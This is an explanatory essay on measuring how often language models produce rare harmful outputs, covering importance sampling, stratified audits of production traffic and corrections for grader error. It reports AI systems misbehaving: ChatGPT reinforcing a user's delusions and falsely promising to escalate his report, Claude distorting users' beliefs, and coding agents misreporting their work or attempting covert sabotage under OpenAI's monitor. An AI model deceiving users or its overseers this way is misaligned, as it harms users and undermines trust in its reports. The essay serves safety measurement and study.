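Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how much a few harmless answers prove. They gave five small open models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, without using tricks to get around safety training. They first collected one deterministic answer to each query, generated by always picking the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). They then drew 10,000 answers to each query with the usual randomness. A separate model graded every answer.

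The table gives the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One deterministic answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per query, Llama-3.1-8B refused or deflected nearly every query and looked as safe as Qwen2.5-7B. After 10,000 answers per query, it had given at least one harmful answer to almost three-quarters of the queries.

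The last column gives the share of queries with at least one answer flagged as harmful out of 10,000, not the failure rate. The grader's mistakes can inflate this share. A grader that wrongly flagged, on average, one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries, even if the model never failed. Such mistakes probably don't explain most of the Llama result, because the same grader flagged only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B. To explain it, the grader would have to make mistakes much more often on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

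Failing to reproduce a screenshot is therefore weak evidence against it. If a viral prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a journalist who reruns it 20 times has a 99.8% chance of getting only harmless answers. By the rule of three, the journalist would need about 30,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The company's engineers would need just as many, although they can automate them.

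In the Gemini case, PPC Land described posts by X users who continued the shared conversation and received further messages urging the user to die. One wrote that this happened "pretty often" when the message ended with a single extra space, and that waiting a short time or switching accounts seemed to stop it. These were informal tests with no published counts, and they started from a conversation that already contained the "please die" message, which may have made another one more likely. They don't show how probable the first reply was, but they suggest that a tester who leaves out a space or uses a different account may be measuring a different failure rate.

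### Estimating a small probability with fewer samples

Tens of thousands of reruns are affordable for one prompt but expensive for thousands. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. It uses a second version of the model that is more prone to fail, and then corrects for the difference between the two versions:

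1. Fix the context c, meaning everything that the model receives before it answers.
2. Draw k answers from the failure-prone version.
3. Grade each answer x, setting h(x) to 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not.
4. For each harmful answer, calculate its probability under the real model, p(x | c), and under the failure-prone version, q(x | c). The first divided by the second is the answer's weight.
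5. Add up the weights and divide by k.

As a formula, with xᵢ standing for the i-th answer:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Suppose that 200 of 500 answers from the failure-prone version are harmful, and that each of these is 4,000 times as likely under that version as under the real model. Each harmful answer has a weight of 1/4,000, so the weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If the engineers had instead drawn 500 answers from the real model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

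The weights work because they undo the change in sampling. If the failure-prone version gives a harmful answer 4,000 times as often as the real model does, each occurrence counts as 1/4,000 of a failure. Over many repetitions of the procedure, the estimates average to exactly the true probability, provided that the failure-prone version can produce every harmful answer that the real model can.

A single estimate can still be badly wrong. If the real model sometimes fails in a way that the second version almost never does, most runs will include no examples of that failure and give a figure that is too low, while an occasional run will include one and give a figure that is far too high. A version that fails more often produces more harmful answers to count, but it may also differ more from the real model, which makes the weights less stable. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the queries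 to find a good compromise between getting more harmful answers and keeping the weights stable.

The method needed only 500 to 1,000 samples to produce estimates that agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. For example, about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method was also at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at measuring flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, and its advantage was greatest for the rarer failures.

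That agreement covers only part of the range. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any query whose 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, since there was nothing to compare. Some of their estimates are far below anything ordinary sampling could confirm, and one is as low as five in a trillion. Those figures may be right, but they depend on the mathematics and on a well-chosen second version, and there is no independent check on them.

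In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a related method to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They warn that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used. Their example is harmless, but it shows that the approach isn't limited to refusals of dangerous requests.

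Only Google could use Angell and colleagues' version of importance sampling on Gemini, because it requires access to the model's internal parameters. They tested it only on single questions and on models that do not reason before answering. But a viral conversation is easier to handle than multi-turn chats in general, because the user's messages already exist. Engineers can treat the transcript up to the harmful reply as the context and sample only the reply.

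### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the queries 25 times each while keeping the meaning. The rewrites resembled the different ways users might ask the same thing, and were not attempts to get around safety training. Some changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst of 25 rewrites. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst rewrite raised the chance from about one in 8 million to 28%. A typical rewrite would have made less difference. But a company that tested only the original wording would probably have found nothing in 100,000 reruns and might have called the failure practically impossible, while a user who phrased the request slightly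 differently could have got a harmful answer within a few tries.

The same result should make critics cautious. If a viral prompt fails 19% of the time, that is no reason to think similar requests fail as often. The prompt may have gone viral because its wording happened to be the most likely of many to cause the failure.

### A lower limit that holds with certainty

An importance sampling estimate can be too high or too low. A Clopper-Pearson limit can also be wrong, but only in a known share of samples. Nazeri and colleagues developed a search that gives a lower limit on a single prompt's failure probability, and this limit never exceeds the true value.

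A language model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a complete answer. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers that the search finds gives a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer. Further searching can raise this limit but not lower it.

Nazeri and colleagues let each method generate 1,000 tokens, enough for only a few answers. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. For a question about how to rob a bank, the search found a lower limit of about one in 750,000 at one randomness setting, while the Clopper-Pearson upper limit was 10%, so the true rate could be anywhere in between. For some prompts and settings, the lower limit was below one in a billion billion, too small to have any practical meaning.

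The certainty also depends on the definition of harm. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so the limit is certain only for answers containing those terms.

After a viral case, a company already has one harmful reply, so it can set a lower limit on the failure rate in that context without searching for examples. If it has kept the exact context and model, it can calculate the probability of the model producing that reply word for word. The result will usually be tiny, because the total probability is split among countless near-identical variants of a long reply. The company should never present this number as the failure rate, but engineers can use it as a starting point and add the probabilities of the variants.

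### What to test after a viral case

In the statements about Gemini carried by Tom's Guide, CBS News and Fox Business, Google did not say how many times it reran the conversation, whether it tried other wordings or whether it looked for similar replies to other users. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly Google investigated.

Engineers need to save the exact context of the harmful output before they repair anything. This includes the conversation, system prompt, model version and settings, down to details as small as a trailing space. They can then rerun the conversation tens of thousands of times, or use importance sampling, to estimate how often the failure happens. They should separately record what the model wrote and what the user would have seen after any safety filters, since a filter may block most of the harmful replies.

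Next, they should test variations. For Gemini, these might include the same homework questions in different words, questions about related subjects such as elder abuse, and conversations of different lengths. The variations should resemble what users type. Prompts that engineers write to provoke the worst reply are useful for finding weaknesses, but they would overstate the average failure rate.

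The company then needs to search its logs for similar requests, so that it can convert the failure probability per request into a number of failures. Suppose it finds 50,000 similar requests a month, and tests on a random sample of them give an average failure probability of one in 20,000. The company should expect about 2.5 failures a month, or 30 a year, whether or not anyone posts them. If one failure was posted that year, the chance that any given failure gets posted would be somewhere around one in 30, though an estimate based on a single post is very uncertain.

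A search for similar requests would still miss cases where the same failure followed a different kind of request. If Gemini could give a hostile reply to a student who asked about ageing, it might also give one to someone who asked about tax. The company should therefore also search for similar replies to any request. A keyword search would find only replies that share some wording with the viral one, so its count would be a minimum.

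## How can a developer count a rare failure in its own traffic?

A developer can estimate how often a failure happens in production traffic, meaning users' real conversations with a released system, from user reports, automatic flags or a random sample. Only the random sample gives an unbiased rate by itself, which means that if the developer repeated the sampling many times and graded every conversation correctly, the estimates would average out to the true rate.

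### Reports, flags and random samples

User reports are good at revealing problems nobody was looking for. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a surge of emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt it understood them as no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes this as one of the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some users. The emails gave OpenAI a reason to investigate, but no way to calculate a rate. They also weren't complaints, so a company that counted only complaints would have missed them.

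Ratings have a similar weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Some users try to report a failure and don't succeed. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had led to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised this was false and said that OpenAI needed to know, ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally", which Adler calls a false promise. A less sceptical user might have believed it and never contacted the company.

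Companies can also look for complaints that users make in passing. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which a reasoning model reads how users respond to an answer and works out what went wrong. This can uncover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to define, but it is less suitable for counting them, because users who don't notice a bad answer have no reason to object to it.

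A classifier is a program that scores each conversation for signs of a particular problem and flags those that score above a threshold. It can cover all traffic, but the number of flags depends on where the company sets the threshold. Lowering it produces more flags even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The classifier will also flag some harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones. To find out how many, graders have to read both flagged and unflagged conversations.

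Random sampling avoids these problems, and social media companies adopted it before chatbot developers did. Facebook (2019) argued for measuring prevalence, or how often people see violating content, because some posts reach far more people than others. AI search summaries also vary in how many people see them, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so a random sample of replies already reflects what people saw.

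The drawback of random sampling is the amount of grading it requires. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that estimating a probability of about 1 in 100,000 may take around a million random samples. That many would contain about ten failures, so graders would spend nearly all their time on conversations in which nothing went wrong.

### Two-stage sampling

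A company can combine a classifier with random sampling to find more failures for the same amount of reading:

1. A cheap classifier scores every conversation.
2. The company divides the conversations into groups, or strata, by score.
3. It draws a random sample from each group, taking a much larger share of the high-scoring conversations than of the rest.
4. Graders read the sampled conversations.
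5. The company weights each harmful conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the chance was 1 in 50, the conversation counts as 50.

The weights correct for the deliberate imbalance in the sample, as in importance sampling. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations, and the classifier gives 100,000 of them a high score.

| | High scores | All other conversations |
|---|---|---|
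| Conversations | 100,000 | 99.9 million |
| Conversations read | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 50 | 1 in 4,995 |
| Harmful conversations found | 200 | 0 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 10,000 | 0 |
| 95% upper confidence bound | 11,200 | 15,000 |

The best estimate is 10,000 harmful conversations, or 1 in 10,000. But by the rule of three, finding no failures in 20,000 unflagged conversations means the rate among all unflagged conversations could still be as high as 3 in 20,000, which is about 15,000 conversations. The total could therefore be as high as about 25,000, or 1 in 4,000.

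Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged traffic. Sampling error in the high-scoring group could add about 1,200 conversations to the estimate, while sampling error in the unflagged group could add twelve times as many. If graders had found one harmful conversation among the 20,000 unflagged ones, it would have represented 4,995 conversations and raised the estimate by half.

Without the classifier, graders could read the same number of conversations, 22,000, chosen at random from all traffic. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, they would expect to find about two failures. If they found exactly two, the one-sided 95% limits on the total number of failures in the traffic would be about 1,600 and 28,600. Two-stage sampling raises the lower limit to about 8,900 but only reduces the upper limit to about 25,000. The classifier is therefore much more useful for showing that a problem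 is at least a certain size than for showing that it is rare.

A company could easily overlook the uncertainty from the unflagged group, because a standard formula leaves it out. As with the textbook interval for a single sample, a group with no observed failures adds nothing to the standard error. In this example, the formula gives 10,000 plus or minus 1,300. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one, has the same problem, because samples drawn from 20,000 clean conversations are always clean. The company has to calculate a separate bound for the unflagged group and include it in the published range.

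To reduce that bound from 15,000 conversations to 1,000, graders would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures. The company could instead estimate what share of harmful conversations the classifier catches. If it catches 90%, the 10,000 harmful conversations with high scores imply that it missed only about 1,100. The company could measure this share by running the classifier on conversations already known to be harmful. But many of those will be known because a user or an earlier classifier noticed them, so they are probably easier to detect than those no one has found.

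### Choosing how heavily to favour suspicious cases

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used a version of this method every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that went to violating content. Instead of dividing posts into two groups, Pinterest gives each post its own sampling weight:

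w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here C is the number of views the post received that day and s is a risk score from an existing safety model. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives even a post with a very low score some chance of selection. This is necessary because weighting cannot correct for posts that could never be selected.

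Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ on an artificial population in which 0.5% of posts broke the rules, sampling 10,000 posts each time. Raising γ from 0, which ignores the risk score, to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, because the share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Low-scoring posts are rarely sampled at such a high γ, so each one gets a very large weight, and a single violation among them can dominate the result.

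In production, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations in samples of the same size by using the risk score. The score can also deteriorate without biasing the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made it much worse at separating violations from acceptable posts, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, though the interval became 63% wider. This is a good reason to use a classifier to choose what to read rather than to count failures.

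An AI model then labels the sampled posts, and its mistakes can still bias the rate. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which Dobi and colleagues attribute partly to users not reporting content they were looking for. The same seems likely for chatbots, because some people ask for the harmful answers they receive.

Violations are much more common in Dobi and colleagues' artificial population than in the traffic of many chatbot developers. At a rate of 0.5%, a plain sample of 10,000 contains about 50 violations. At one in a million, it would usually contain none, and a sample that captured eleven times as many on average would still usually contain none. For very rare violations, Dobi and colleagues suggest larger samples or weekly totals.

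Pinterest's system produces a daily estimate, with a confidence interval, of the rate at which users see violating content. Outsiders can learn how the system measures this rate and how much its sampling has improved, but the company keeps the actual rates for sensitive policies confidential.

### What OpenAI's 2025 percentages describe

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the share of users and messages that showed signs of three kinds of distress or dependence. These are absolute figures, but they are easy to mistake for failure rates. The report also gives the fall, after a model update, in answers that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines.

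| Subject | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The percentages of users and messages measure what people wrote to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Many of them may have received good answers, so it would be wrong to cite 1.2 million as the number of people ChatGPT harmed each week.

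The suicide figures also use different definitions. The 0.15% figure for users covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the 0.05% figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts, so dividing one by the other would not show how many such messages each person sent. Adding up the three rows would count some people more than once, because they showed signs of more than one problem.

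OpenAI reported only relative falls in bad answers in production traffic, which are compatible with very different final rates. A 65% fall could take the share of bad answers from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. For the 0.05% of messages that are about suicide, a final share of 7% would mean one bad answer in about 29,000 messages overall, and 0.35% would mean one in about 570,000.

OpenAI's test results cannot fill this gap because the company chose test conversations that were likely to cause failures. It warns that the error rates are not representative of average production traffic. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated grader rated 91% of the new model's answers compliant, up from 77% for the previous version. On similar mental-health conversations, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. The improvement also differed between testing and production,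 with bad answers falling by 89% in the mental-health test but by 65% in production.

OpenAI gave no sample sizes or confidence intervals for the shares of users and messages. It said that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and that catching a useful proportion of unsafe conversations means accepting some false alarms. These caveats are substantial for figures as small as 0.01%. OpenAI later measured how often bad outputs occurred in production, and Williams and colleagues used those measurements to check their forecasts.

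### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues published rates for something closer to a failure, and described their method in much more detail. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which they divided into three types:

- **Reality distortion potential:** Claude could lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming a delusion.
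- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments over to Claude.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user lets Claude make or carry out personal decisions, such as what to say to a partner.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user showed malicious intent. It passed 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%, to the larger Claude Opus 4.5, which rated each type of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

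Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two types were less common, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the reality distortion rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases.

The count depends heavily on which severity levels are counted. Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, which is about 0.5% of the sample and six times the severe rate. They analysed 13,172 with moderate or severe action distortion potential, or about 0.9%. Reality distortion potential was the most common type among severe cases, but action distortion potential was more common when moderate cases were included.

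Rates also differ widely between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of use. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if nothing changed for people seeking relationship advice.

The researchers separately looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, beyond the potential for one. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action that conflicted with their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to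 say so.

The study resembles two-stage sampling, except that Opus did not rate even a small sample of the 1.39 million conversations that the screener rejected. The published rates therefore count those conversations as containing no cases. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the screener rejected 11.7% of those that Opus considered moderate or severe. If it missed the same share of severe reality distortion in the main sample, the rate would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%.

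That correction is uncertain because the test conversations came from users who had chosen to give feedback. The screener rejected 78% of them, compared with 93% of the main sample. Having Opus also rate 20,000 randomly chosen rejects would have been a more direct check and taken fairly little compute. If it had found no severe reality distortion, the upper bound on missed cases would have been about 208 conversations, or 0.014% of the full sample.

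The human check was also small. One person rated 50 conversations for each of the three types and four related factors, such as user vulnerability. Opus's severity rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A difference of one level can decide whether a case counts as severe. The study's narrow confidence intervals account only for sampling error. Sharma and colleagues say their results should not be treated as "high-precision estimates".

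### Monitoring every session of an internal system

OpenAI used a model to monitor the AI coding agents that its own staff use, which have access to some of the company's internal systems. Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed tens of millions of the agents' sessions over about five months, including their reasoning and actions. Because the monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic, sampling error hardly matters, but the count still depends on how accurate the monitor was.

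About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which staff investigated, and none triggered the highest level. These numbers don't give a useful failure rate. The total of "tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 90 million, so the alert rate could be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90,000. Many of the alerts also came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately tried to make the agents fail, and a rate for ordinary use would exclude those sessions.

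The absence of top-level alerts is strong evidence only if the monitor would have recognised a case that warranted one. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently estimate how many problems the monitor missed in ordinary use. The monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported and found others too, but employees are most likely to report obvious incidents. The monitor also caught every case in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code covertly, though OpenAI acknowledged the test was unrealistically simple.

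Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, was outside the monitor's coverage. With 20 million sessions, that could still be up to 20,000 sessions, twenty times the number of alerts. If staff use unusual setups for unusual tasks, those sessions may also be riskier than average.

OpenAI described three kinds of misbehaviour as common, including agents misreporting what they had done, though each affected less than 1% of traffic. A company responding to a viral failure might well call the same frequency rare.

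### What the logs leave out

Deployment telemetry, the data a developer collects automatically from production traffic, rarely covers every use of a model. Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations came only from its consumer chat service, so the results don't cover businesses that build Claude into their own products. A company might also have to exclude users who opt out of data collection, some of whom may do so because they discuss sensitive subjects. If a company's figures leave out 20% of traffic, and failures are five times as common in the excluded traffic, the true overall rate would be 1.8 times the published one.

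Old conversations may also be missing. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated to study changes over the previous year. They found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential had become more common in these conversations, but they could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings. A company that wants to publish trends needs to take regular random samples and record the results before it deletes the conversations.

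Harm that builds up over time is harder to count, even when the logs are complete. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's delusions for nearly a month, and the transcripts are longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so single messages showed the warning signs in this case. In other cases, each message might look acceptable while the overall pattern is harmful.

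Randomly sampling conversations is a poor way to find patterns that span several of them. If someone has 30 conversations in a month and the company samples one conversation in 1,000, the sample has a 3% chance of including any of them and only a 0.04% chance of including two or more, so graders would almost never see how one conversation led to another. The company could instead choose users at random and have graders follow each person's conversations over several weeks. This would also give a failure rate per user.

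AI agents raise a similar problem because a series of permitted actions can cause harm. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and rebuilt its safeguards to assess whole sequences of actions.

Some harm never appears in the logs. For example, a user may follow bad medical advice, fall ill and not mention it to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and studying several of each user's conversations together, since a single transcript often doesn't show whether the user acted on what Claude told them.

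Human reviewers can't make up for these gaps by reading more. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. A small team can measure a rate better by reading a well-chosen random sample than by working through a queue of the most alarming flags. The queue is still needed to help people in danger, so a company that uses the same reviewers for both tasks has to reserve some of their time for the sample.

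### Privacy and aggregate analysis

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, so there is a good case for limiting how many of these conversations other people read. Anthropic's study used Clio, a tool that analyses conversations automatically and gives researchers statistics and summaries of groups of similar ones. Nobody read the raw text of the 1.5 million conversations.

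This protects users but makes errors harder to find. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. Their human check used conversations that users had submitted feedback on, so it measured the classifier's accuracy on a different population from the one in the main results. Asking randomly chosen users for permission to read their conversations would be better, but those with the most sensitive conversations might be the most likely to refuse.

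A sampling audit counts failures in a sample drawn by a known random procedure, so people need to read relatively few conversations. In the example with 100 million conversations, graders read about one in 4,500. A model could grade most of those, and trained reviewers could check a random subset with names and other identifying details removed. This would still intrude on users' privacy somewhat, and following individual users for weeks would intrude considerably more. Following users may be justified for studying failures that involve suicide or delusions, but not for factual errors about pizza.

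Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding the results. A company can publish the number of conversations in each group, how many of them graders read, how many of those were harmful, and the resulting confidence bound without revealing anything a user wrote. The main exception is a breakdown so detailed that a count of one or two could identify someone, but the company can avoid this risk by combining small groups.

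## How do grading mistakes distort a small rate?

Graders miss some failures and flag some acceptable outputs. Sensitivity is the share of failures that a grader catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. When failures are rare, a specificity slightly below 100% can produce more false alarms than there are failures.

Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity checks a million outputs. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,900 acceptable ones, or about 1,000. That makes about 1,090 flags, so the rate of flagged outputs is about eleven times the true rate of harmful ones.

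The same grader would do little damage to the estimate if failures were common.

| True rate | Raw rate | Raw rate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.09% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.109% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 101 |

The grader flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs, so the raw rate never falls below 0.1%, however safe the chatbot becomes. If Google's "less than one in every 7 million" came from a model's unchecked flags on a random sample, the model must have wrongly flagged fewer than one acceptable overview in 7 million. More likely, people confirmed the violations, or Google counted known cases.

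A grader can also make a chatbot look too safe by missing harmful outputs. If a sample of one million outputs contains 100 harmful ones, and the grader catches one in five of them with no false alarms, it flags 20. The company then reports a rate of 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

When a grader misses a given share of failures, the measured rate falls by that share, however rare the failures are. False alarms add a nearly fixed amount, so they distort a small rate more than a large one. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's grader mainly to avoid false alarms. They also treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the cases behind it.

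### Correcting the raw rate

If the company knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the raw rate. The raw rate combines the failures that the grader catches with the acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags:

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

raw rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

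and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, the numerator is 0.00109 + 0.999 − 1, or 0.00009, and the denominator is 0.899. Dividing them gives 0.0001, the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

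The correction works well when failures are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate what share of skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, have security vulnerabilities. The classifier had 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity, and it flagged 26.1% of skills. The corrected rate was 26.5%, close to the flagged rate because missed vulnerabilities and false alarms almost cancelled out. If the same classifier had flagged 6% of skills, the corrected rate would have been about 0.3%.

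### Why the correction breaks down for rare failures

The company has to estimate specificity from a sample, and a tiny error in that estimate can make the corrected rate badly wrong. In the example with a million outputs, if the company estimates specificity at 99.91% instead of 99.90%, the corrected rate doubles to about 2 in 10,000. If it estimates 99.89%, the corrected rate is below zero. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Using 80% instead of 90% raises the corrected rate by only an eighth.

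Analysts usually replace a negative corrected rate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so any raw rate below 3.2% becomes zero. But with only 94 pairs, the real false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A corrected rate of zero therefore means only that the grader's errors could account for all the flags, and some may still be real cases.

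Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is

√[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here r is the raw rate, t is the corrected rate, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The machine graded n outputs, and people checked its grades on m₀ acceptable outputs and m₁ harmful ones. When a failure is rare, t is close to zero, so the sensitivity term is also close to zero and the specificity term dominates.

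Suppose people check the grader on 100 harmful and 10,000 acceptable outputs. The 95% interval for the true rate then runs from zero to about 8 in 10,000. Even if people could read a million acceptable outputs, which would make a machine grader unnecessary, the interval would still run from almost zero to 2 in 10,000.

Having people read the 1,090 flagged outputs takes much less work. If they judge correctly, they confirm 90 as harmful and discard the 1,000 false alarms, so no one has to estimate specificity. Dividing 90 by the grader's 90% sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 harmful outputs, with a 95% interval of about 80 to 123 if the sensitivity is accurate. For rare failures, a company should therefore remove false alarms by having people read the flagged outputs, and use the formula only to correct for harmful outputs the grader missed.

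### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the machine's rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. A machine grades everything, people grade a small random sample, and the company subtracts the machine's average error in that sample:

estimate = machine's rate on all outputs − (machine's rate − human rate, both on the sample)

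Suppose the machine flags 12% of all outputs. In the sample that people also graded, it flags 11% and people flag 8%. The machine's rate is 3 percentage points too high in the sample, so subtracting 3 points from 12% gives an estimate of 9%. A refined version of this method, called PPI++, gives the machine's labels less weight when they are less informative.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples whenever the grader is imperfect and people label a random sample. They also compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the Rogan-Gladen intervals were almost uninformative at 76 to 96 points wide.

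But Chen and colleagues simulated only true rates between 10% and 90%. Their variance formulas give a less encouraging result for the example with a million outputs. Using only human labels on 10,000 random outputs gives a standard error of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary PPI raises it to 3.2 in 10,000, because the sample contains about ten false alarms for each real failure, and chance variation in the number of false alarms adds noise. PPI++ avoids this by giving the machine's labels almost no weight, so its standard error is only about 4% smaller than with human labels alone.

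A company could try to improve its estimate by giving people more harmful outputs to label, but PPI assumes that the labelled sample resembles the traffic. If half the labelled outputs were harmful, PPI would estimate a rate of about 5%, some 500 times too high. To correct this, the company would have to weight each labelled output according to its chance of selection. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it measures sensitivity on harmful outputs and specificity on acceptable ones, so the mix of the two in the labelled sample doesn't bias the estimate.

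Correcting a measured rate for grading mistakes assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on the labelled outputs as in the traffic. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on exam questions, measuring the grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.53 on answers from one model and 0.18 on answers from another. Using one model's calibration for both could reverse the comparison, giving high confidence that the better model was worse.

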